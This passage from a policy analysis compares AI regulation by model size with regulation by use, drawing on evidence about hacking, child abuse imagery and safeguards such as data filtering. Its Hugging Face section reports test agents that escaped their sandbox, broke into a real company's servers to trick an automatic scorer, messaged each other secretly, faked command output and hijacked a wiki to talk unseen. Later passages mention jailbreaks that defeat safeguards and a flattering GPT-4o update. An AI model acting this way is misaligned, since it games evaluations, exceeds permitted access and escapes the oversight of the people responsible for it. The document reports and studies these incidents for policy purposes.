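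Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where an agent has to find and carry out a series of attacks without help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. The version that Anthropic gave its partners completed one of them in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the simulations differ from a real network with security staff on duty, and AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

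### How smaller models compare

Even the largest companies' models differ widely in cyber ability. CyScenarioBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, requires a model to carry out cyber tasks from start to finish. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none, but a rule based on company size would cover all five models.

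Small models seem to do better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system, and AISLE doesn't claim that these models can build a complete attack. Nothing in Epoch AI's review suggests that a small model comes close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

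Open-weight models, whatever their size, may catch up with Mythos Preview. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to eight months in general ability. If that lag holds here, and the usual trend reaches Mythos Preview's level about seven months after April 2026, anyone could download an equivalent model between about March and July 2027. This estimate is very rough because Epoch AI's interval is so wide. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

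### What criminals and spies have done

In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid.

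Both cases came before Mythos Preview, so serious misuse did not require the most capable hacking model. Both came to light because Anthropic was monitoring its own service. Nobody can monitor a downloaded model in the same way, so it is hard to know how much misuse goes undetected. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI hacking largely as a hypothetical danger in 2025 but described real attacks by states a year later.

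The American state laws on frontier AI might not count a similar campaign as a catastrophic risk, because people oversaw the attacks and spying rarely causes $1 billion in damage.

Criminals may not need a model that can find new flaws. When a software company releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack machines that haven't been updated. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that hackers are getting better at using AI for this. Google's researchers think this approach may be easier or more efficient than looking for unknown flaws.

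### Flaws found and flaws exploited

The annual number of publicly recorded software flaws has more than doubled. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells data about flaws, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has remained at about 1.4 per cent.

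If the number of listed flaws doubles and the percentage that attackers exploit stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws, so a steady percentage is not necessarily reassuring. The public tracker Zero Day Clock avoids using this percentage because more organisations can now add flaws to the official list, which increases the total without any change in what attackers do. It is better to look at the number of listed flaws and the number exploited separately.

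*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers, who use the US government's list of exploited flaws.

| Source | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
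| Hinton, October 2026 against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Greig, January to August 2026 | From 5,045 a month to 10,740 | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Exploited flaws are increasing in all three counts, but more slowly than published flaws. Google's figures average about 11 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026, an increase of about two-thirds. None of these counts measures harm directly, because a flaw that affects a single blog counts the same as one that affects a thousand hospitals.

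Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI and could confirm attacks on only 14 (1.3 per cent). Anthropic had claimed 23,019 findings by May, but only 126 had appeared on the public list when Garrity wrote, and attackers had used just one. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442. Garrity concludes that the danger was overhyped and the effect so far "real but modest".

His figures support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. If defenders find a flaw first, attackers may never be able to use it, so a low rate of exploitation could mean that Project Glasswing was working. The figures also come mostly from a period when Anthropic was choosing who could use its strongest hacking model, so they can't show what would have happened if everyone could have used it.

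Defenders have less time than before. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier half-years.

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but there were no reports of mass attacks. This suggests that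 defenders can sometimes move quickly enough, though a quieter attack might take longer to discover.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the main one as a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on it gained access to the internet, looked for answers to the test and, with no human attacker involved, broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026. OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later and announced its involvement the next day.

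METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

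A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable to Sol in scale, so a regulator who knew only their sizes would have had little reason to worry more about one than the other. The number of agents running on each model may explain part of the difference in activity.

The damage seems to have been limited. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But Hugging Face is a real company, so the break-in partly answers the question that AISI's simulations left open. It doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere.

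### Which laws applied

Use-based AI rules barely applied, because the agents weren't serving a customer and testing a model's hacking ability is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The main British hacking offence, meanwhile, requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended that. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that the law may therefore not cover careless testing.

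HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the British and European rules on reporting a breach of personal data are the same whether or not the attacker was human. But the duty to report falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, which in this case was the victim. California has since sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

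The state laws written for frontier AI did not clearly require a report either. Only California's was in force in July. The harm was too small to qualify under that law, so the only reporting category that might have applied was the one for models that deceive their developers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that this category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

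KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as an evaluation that the law excludes. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Their reading fits the law's wording better, but the incident may still fall outside the law. They doubt that it showed the materially greater risk of catastrophe that the law also requires, and it is uncertain whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Greenblatt reports that agents had faked the output of some commands but rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

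The California law requires a developer to report an incident only if it knows that the incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but officials need the report to judge that risk. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards, including events involving unreleased models. Since California requires little more than a date and a short summary, lowering the threshold would add very little work for developers.

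California does better than the EU before an incident, because SB 53 expressly covers the risks of a company using its own models internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds no equally explicit provision in the AI Act and considers it an open question whether the Act covers models used only internally.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the Act's exemption for testing probably puts the break-in outside the EU's reporting duty. The argument that developers' duties apply while a model is still being developed is reasonable for models meant for customers, but weaker for a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

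OpenAI did send the Commission a report about another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. Outside researchers had discovered the activity, not OpenAI or the AI Office, and even a well-written reporting duty depends on the developer noticing an incident.

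### When a rule begins and whom it covers

A law could have covered the Hugging Face break-in in advance only by placing a duty on OpenAI that began during training or testing. The same is probably true of the Medicare portal breach. The simplest way to do this is to bind the largest developers as companies, because the rule then applies whether or not they plan to release a particular model. A compute threshold could also work if the duties began when the training run crossed it. A rule for every general-purpose model would have failed if it took effect only at release.

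The evidence on exploits also favours strict duties for the most capable models. Mythos Preview had abilities that other models lacked, and Anthropic's decision to restrict it gave defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. That decision was voluntary, and another company might have chosen differently. A frontier rule could require developers to test for hacking ability, keep that testing secure and check who gets access to a model with fewer safeguards. It would need to let defenders get access, including volunteers who maintain free software and have no large company to vouch for them.

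Extending those duties to every model would bring little benefit at present. Small models may help people find flaws, but defenders need that help too, and there is little evidence that small models can carry out whole attacks. A short test would still be useful for open-weight models approaching Mythos Preview's level, because a developer can't check users or restore safeguards after publishing the weights. Some of those developers may fall below a frontier law's thresholds.

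Rules about AI uses would do little to stop a criminal or an escaped AI agent, but rules for the people who run software can reduce the damage from both. Garrity cites a US government directive that recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Such a rule protects a hospital whether its attacker uses Mythos, a small open model or no AI at all. A government that combines model rules with use rules could easily add it for hospitals and other critical services, although it isn't a risk tier for AI.

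## Evidence on child sexual abuse material

Making sexual images of children does not take a model with rare abilities, as hacking at the level of Mythos Preview does. Offenders were already making them in 2023 with image models that ran on home computers and fell far below any compute threshold in law. If most abuse images come from small models that anyone can download, these images are a better reason than weapons or hacking to write rules that apply to models of any size. The evidence that most do is indirect, because nobody publishes a count of abuse images by the model that made them.

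### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and gets websites to remove it. How fast the problem grew in 2025 depends on which of its figures one uses. IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) gives the totals, and its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports.

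| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| AI videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | Up 26,385% |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

Videos account for all the growth in the first row, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. It then rose sharply, from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Swings this large probably depend partly on where analysts looked and what the public reported. In 2023 the IWF found 20,254 AI images posted on a single dark-web forum in one month, and it judged nearly 3,000 of the 11,000 it examined to be illegal.

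AI material still accounts for a small share of confirmed reports. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* puts the IWF's total for 2025 at 311,610, so fewer than 0.2 per cent involved realistic AI material. A report usually refers to a web page, which may contain one image or thousands.

The true share could be higher. Desmarais (2026), in *Infinite violations*, explains that analysts look for signs of AI generation, such as obvious mistakes in the picture. As generators improve, they make fewer mistakes, so analysts may count some AI images as photographs. The IWF also can't count what people make but never share.

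AI videos tend to be more extreme than others. Sixty-five per cent of them fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). Many also involve real children. The factsheet describes offenders using AI images to blackmail children, and a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. In the first half of 2026, under-18s in Britain made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, more than in all of 2025 (CADE, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*). Some of those fakes may not have involved AI.

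### Abuse images in the training data

The factsheet supports the idea that small models matter most. It describes offenders taking off-the-shelf models, adapting them to make abuse images, and selling the results to other offenders. They can do this only with models whose weights they can download, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known.

Its developers trained the early versions on parts of LAION-5B, a list published by a German non-profit in 2022 that links to more than five billion captioned pictures. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that 3,226 entries in the list pointed to suspected abuse images. Much of his search compared digital fingerprints with those of known material, so he did not have to look at the pictures. Outside organisations confirmed that more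 than a thousand of the suspected images were abuse material.

The suspected images made up roughly one in 1.8 million entries, so a developer could easily miss them. LAION withdrew the list, removed 2,236 links, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face that same month, but people had been downloading and adapting it for almost two years. Thiel thought the illegal images had probably influenced what the models could produce, but did not think removing them would be enough to make a model safe.

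Large developers now search their training data more carefully, which has raised the American count of AI-related abuse reports. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the US clearing house for abuse reports had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon. Amazon had found known abuse images in data it had collected for training, and said it removed them before using the data. Treating the million reports as a count of AI-generated images is therefore a serious error.

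### The Grok scandal

The best-known case of misuse involved xAI, one of the largest AI companies. In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of these 23,000 probably wouldn't meet a legal definition of abuse material, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the IWF's. But if at least a tenth were illegal, Grok made more than a quarter as many illegal images in eleven days as the IWF found from all AI tools in 2025.

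The hypothesis about small models is only partly right. Small models can make this material, and offenders who want the most extreme images have good reason to prefer a model they can alter and run in private. But a large company's product can also make sexualised images of children in huge numbers if its safeguards are poor. The evidence supports disregarding model size when setting rules more clearly than it supports the claim that small models cause most of the harm.

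Authorities in several countries acted within weeks:

| Place | What happened in early 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Online Safety Act |
| Britain | The Information Commissioner opened an investigation | Data protection law |
| EU | The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January | Digital Services Act |
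| Ireland | The Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February | EU data protection law |
| France | Prosecutors widened an existing inquiry and searched X's Paris offices | Criminal law |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop | State law |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Regulators temporarily blocked Grok | Rules on online content |

Legislators did not write any of these laws specifically for AI models. The authorities could act because Grok was part of a social network, used people's photographs or produced illegal images. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's chapter on models.

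SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of people in Britain seeing illegal content, and whether it updated that assessment before making significant changes. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. X soon restricted photo editing. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept the investigation open (CMS, *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*). It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October, nine months after it began (Ofcom, 2026).

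The case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, which is mainly about content that users share or search for. Ofcom announced in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the making of illegal images with the standalone Grok app. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act to illegal AI-generated content, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*. Wiggin also describes a new offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

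### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

British law already prohibited making, possessing or sharing AI-generated abuse images, but it did not cover the adapted models that produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" abuse images, including programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

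If a man in Leeds downloads an ordinary image model and retrains it to make abuse images, he commits the offence when he adapts the model, even if the police never find a picture. Anyone who buys the adapted model from him also commits it, unless they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A site that unknowingly hosts his file is not liable if it removes the file promptly on finding out. The offence also applies to British companies that act abroad, and to directors who agree to what their company does.

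But the company that trained the original model didn't make it for this purpose, and the factsheet confirms that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". So this law would probably not have applied to Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. Burton noted early on, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, that a separate ban on "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, might not cover products with many purposes either.

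The offence also cannot take effect until ministers choose a start date. They had not brought it into force by 25 August 2026, almost four months after the Act became law. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) warned police forces in July that many of the Act's other provisions were not yet in force either.

### Testing without committing a crime

A developer that tests whether its model can make child sexual abuse images may produce illegal material in the process. Under British law, making such an image is a crime even if the tester deletes it immediately and only wanted to fix the model. By contrast, a developer can test whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent by having a chemist check them, without making any of the poison.

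Developers can check whether a model refuses a request, but they can't lawfully find out what it would produce if the refusal failed. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) wrote that developers couldn't identify when safeguards failed or verify that their fixes worked.

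The 2026 Act allows ministers to create a defence for testers they authorise. Ministers can set conditions, charge fees and make it an offence to break the conditions. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming children.

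This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester still risks prosecution until ministers have written regulations and authorised that tester. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) confirms that Parliament must also approve the regulations.

Even then, testing will be voluntary. When the government announced the plan, the children's charity NSPCC argued that developers should have to test their models. A legislator who agreed could not just add a check for abuse images to a short standard test for every model, because few small companies could meet strict conditions for handling illegal material, and most governments would not want thousands of them to try. It would make more sense to let a few authorised bodies do the testing and to require developers of image and video models to submit their models before publishing the weights. These bodies would need enough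 staff, or small developers would face long delays.

### Australia's standards for services and model-sharing sites

Australia's online safety standards, which took effect in December 2024, apply to services and distributors as well as offenders. One category covers "high impact" generative AI services, which people could use to make material such as abuse images. A service falls outside the category if its safeguards reduce that risk to almost nothing. Services within it must take steps to prevent such material, including testing and improving their safeguards. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

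The standards have a separate category for sites that distribute AI models. These sites must prohibit this misuse in their terms of use and enforce those terms. Their duties apply regardless of the model developer's size or spending on training.

The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has used the standards against both kinds of company. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose undressing services drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, some of whom had used them on pictures of schoolchildren. The company blocked Australian users two months later. After the regulator raised concerns with Hugging Face, the site changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to prevent the models from being misused for abuse material. If Hugging Face learns that someone has broken those terms, it has to act.

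This is more than the abandoned Australian guardrails achieved, and it reaches small developers through a site they want to use. But it doesn't prove that offenders now make fewer images. The undressing company's services were still available elsewhere, and an offender who already has a suitable model doesn't need Hugging Face.

### American law on the images

US federal law focuses on the images and the people who handle them. It prohibits abuse images that show an identifiable child, including altered photographs. For images that don't depict a real child, prosecutors generally have to rely on obscenity law, and the Constitution limits how far that law can apply inside the home.

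PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* describes *United States v. Anderegg*, in which prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using a modified version of Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of children. He also allegedly sent some to a minor. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing the images at home. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges followed a 1969 Supreme Court decision protecting the private possession of obscene material and a 2002 decision protecting sexual images that involve no real child.

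The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. It does not create a right to distribute such images, and the charges of producing and distributing them and of sending obscene material to a minor did not depend on it. In 2025 a different appeals court upheld a man's conviction for receiving obscene cartoons of children, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional reasoning behind *Anderegg* has no real counterpart in Britain.

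If American prosecutors can't punish people for keeping these images at home, duties on the companies that supply the tools become more important. A law on tools would face its own constitutional challenge, but the case for it would not depend on what an individual possesses in private.

### A ban on a function

The British offence and the Australian standards are best understood as a third kind of rule, alongside model-level and use-based regulation, that restricts or bans a function. They apply to a tool because of something it can do, whatever its size or other uses. The EU's new ban on systems that make abuse images, part of its 2026 simplification package, works the same way.

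Each of the two versions covers cases that the other misses. Britain's offence depends on why somebody made or adapted the tool. It is closer to a use-based rule and suits cases like that of the man in Leeds, who would never register with a regulator. The Australian and EU rules depend on what a product can foreseeably produce and whether its safeguards are adequate. They suit a product like Grok, and the work they require is closer to what model-level rules would demand, since a company may have to retrain a model or add filters. But the EU's ban doesn't clearly cover a developer that publishes only the weights, and neither the Australian nor the EU rules do much about a man working alone with a copy he has already altered.

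Banning the generation of sexual images of children restricts legitimate users very little, because hardly anyone apart from the police, researchers and authorised testers has a lawful reason to make them. Virologists and security teams do have lawful reasons to ask questions related to weapons and hacking, so a successful ban on these images would be weak evidence that a ban could work in those areas.

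Abuse images are therefore the best reason to regulate models of every size, but a poor reason to regulate every general-purpose model. A small model that sorts email can't make pictures, while Stable Diffusion can but falls below the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. A rule for all image and video generators would cover more of the danger while applying to fewer developers. Language models that write sexual text about children would need separate treatment in countries where such text is illegal.

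Such a rule would come too late for the models that offenders have already downloaded, which will keep working. Britain's offence could still apply to those copies, because it covers possession of an adapted model regardless of when the developer published the original.

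## Who is able to apply a safeguard

Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer fix that copy, see how its owner uses it or take it back. Others can still hinder an attack. For example, a DNA company can refuse an order, and a hospital can update its software. Much of the disagreement about who should have legal duties is about who can prevent the most harm. Supporters of model-level rules mostly focus on the developer, while supporters of use-based rules focus on companies and officials closer to the harm.

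### The cheapest preventer

A well-known principle in legal theory assigns the duty to prevent a harm to the "least-cost avoider", the person who can prevent it most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose sparks from a factory keep setting fire to the surrounding fields. The factory could fit a screen to its chimney for £1,000, or the farmers could clear firebreaks for £10,000. If the factory has to pay for any fire damage, it will buy the screen, which costs £9,000 less than the firebreaks.

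When people can't bargain over a safeguard, the duty to apply it stays with whoever the law assigns it to. With only one farmer, the law's choice might hardly matter, because he could pay the factory to fit the screen. A hundred farmers would find that harder to arrange, and the future victims of a pandemic can't bargain at all.

To apply this to AI, suppose that ten developers could each spend $5 million on making their models harder to trick, and that 20,000 businesses could get the same protection by each spending $10,000 on their own filters. The developers would spend $50 million in total and the businesses $200 million, so the duty belongs with the developers. The duty to check for bias in hiring belongs with the supermarket, because it already has the records of whom it rejected, while a developer would have to collect such records from every business that uses its model. Ritchie uses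 the same reasoning when he calls matching duties to the people best able to carry them out "a core principle of good regulatory design".

A safeguard that costs the developer almost nothing can still be a poor one. It doesn't prevent much if a criminal can easily remove it, and if it stops virologists from doing their jobs, it does harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

### Is safety a property of the model?

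The best-known argument against relying on developers, made in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), is that whether an answer is dangerous usually depends on information the model doesn't have. For instance, a phishing email may tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask her to click a link. The email looks like any other, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the attacker never shows to the model. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails altogether.

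They think the same is true of biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker would ask are ordinary questions about biology. A model that has to guess a user's purpose will help some attackers and turn away some honest users. They therefore want most defences to sit where attackers use a model's output, such as the email scanners that already catch phishing emails regardless of who wrote them. They would still test models, mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would have outsiders do this testing, because a developer would rather not discover a misuse it can't prevent.

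Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Their original example was intimate images made without consent, but they corrected it because a model can't detect whether the person pictured agreed. A developer can only block all nudes, and many do, because customers lose far less from that than they would from a block on writing emails.

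That correction weakens the general argument, because it means a developer can sensibly block a whole category of requests without knowing anyone's purpose if few honest people need it. This is true of working instructions for a nerve agent, but not of questions about growing cells in a laboratory or finding faults in software. Whether such a block is sensible therefore depends on how much a refusal hinders legitimate users, which varies by harm and even by question.

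*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, argues roughly that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide which belong where. Ritchie replies, more practically, that a government can ask a few developers once instead of asking thousands of businesses.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to catch misuse afterwards than to prevent it in the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at the attack itself. They cite the least-cost avoider principle to argue that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The host of a model like ChatGPT is also its developer, so they object more to relying on the model's training than to putting duties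 on the company.

### Safeguards and the people who control them

The table gives a rough judgement of what each safeguard can do about each harm.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Hacking | Abuse images | Works on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Developer | Probably helps | Helps | Doubtful | Helps | Yes, until someone retrains it |
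| Training to refuse | Developer | Helps | Helps | Helps, but hinders defenders | Helps | Weakly |
| Filters and monitoring | Company that hosts the model | Helps | Helps | Helps, but hinders defenders | Helps | No |
| Identity checks | Company that hosts the model | Helps | Helps | Helps | Little use | No |
| Removing harmful models | Model-sharing site | Little use | Little use | Little use | Helps | No |
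| Limits within a product | Deployer | Little use | Little use | Little use | Helps | No |
| Controls outside AI | Suppliers, software makers, police | Control of chemicals | DNA screening | Software repairs | Removal and prosecution | Yes |

The developer controls the first two safeguards, and usually the next two when it runs its own service. But only training data and controls outside AI offer much protection against someone with a downloaded copy of the model.

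### Leaving knowledge out

Most frontier laboratories already remove some dangerous material from their training data, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AISI, is the most useful public test of how well this works. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text for some of them.

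The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on sensitive biology. In the strict version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

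The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and in one format they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. People had undone earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

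They also held up when the researchers retrained them on unrelated articles. This matters because an honest business that adapts a model to its own documents can unintentionally weaken a trained refusal, but it can't accidentally teach the model virology.

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies a document containing it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the document without the model, so the extra danger may be small. They could block this route with a second technique that disrupts a model's processing of a topic, but no combination of defences worked when they used this route together with another kind of attack.

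Ten thousand steps is also not many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs under $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. The text is probably the larger obstacle. The stand-in collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous collection would need experts. Filtering may therefore hinder a beginner a good deal but a state laboratory very little.

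The results for specialised biology tools are more discouraging. The developers of ESM3, a protein-design model, left many viral proteins out of the training data for the version they published. Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of safeguard on an older family of protein models. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected other predictions, and the effect was greater in larger models. But retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability, and even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost only about $80 in computing. A regulator who accepted filtering as the main safeguard for such a tool would be relying on a measure that is very easy to undo.

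Researchers are trying to raise the cost of an attack. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the training text and also had the model actively suppress a subject during training. In a test on medicine with a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than twenty times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. That is a large relative improvement, but if it raised the cost of an attack from $50 to $1,000, it would deter only casual misuse.

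Nobody has shown that filtering training data would work for hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether developers can filter out an ability so closely tied to a useful one. It also notes that filtering did little when OpenAI's researchers tried it on the gpt-oss models, so the details of a filter seem to matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish them. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues could find no frontier developer that had explained precisely what it removed and how it checked the result. A law could require that explanation with little burden.

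### Refusals, filters and identity checks

Developers also train models to refuse, and companies that host models add separate programs that check questions and answers. AISI regularly tries to defeat both. It reports that an expert needed forty times as long to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. But its testers have found such a method for every system they have examined.

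Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that safeguards differ widely between companies, and that AISI attributes this mostly to how much effort each company makes. This is a good argument for a legal duty, because a law can require effort but could do little about differences caused by luck or unsolved science.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety group SaferAI recently gave hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Another group, Far.ai, found hundreds of general methods for defeating the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both of those models come from very large companies, so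 a developer's size doesn't guarantee that it takes care over safeguards.

A company that hosts its model can at least correct a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. A hosting company can also monitor accounts, suspend them and pass evidence to the police.

Identity checks let a host keep a sensitive ability available to the people who need it, as Anthropic does for security professionals. Their effectiveness depends on how reliably the host verifies users. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stricter checks would be more practical for a few thousand virologists than for every customer. Checks would serve little purpose for the ability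 to generate abuse images, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to use it.

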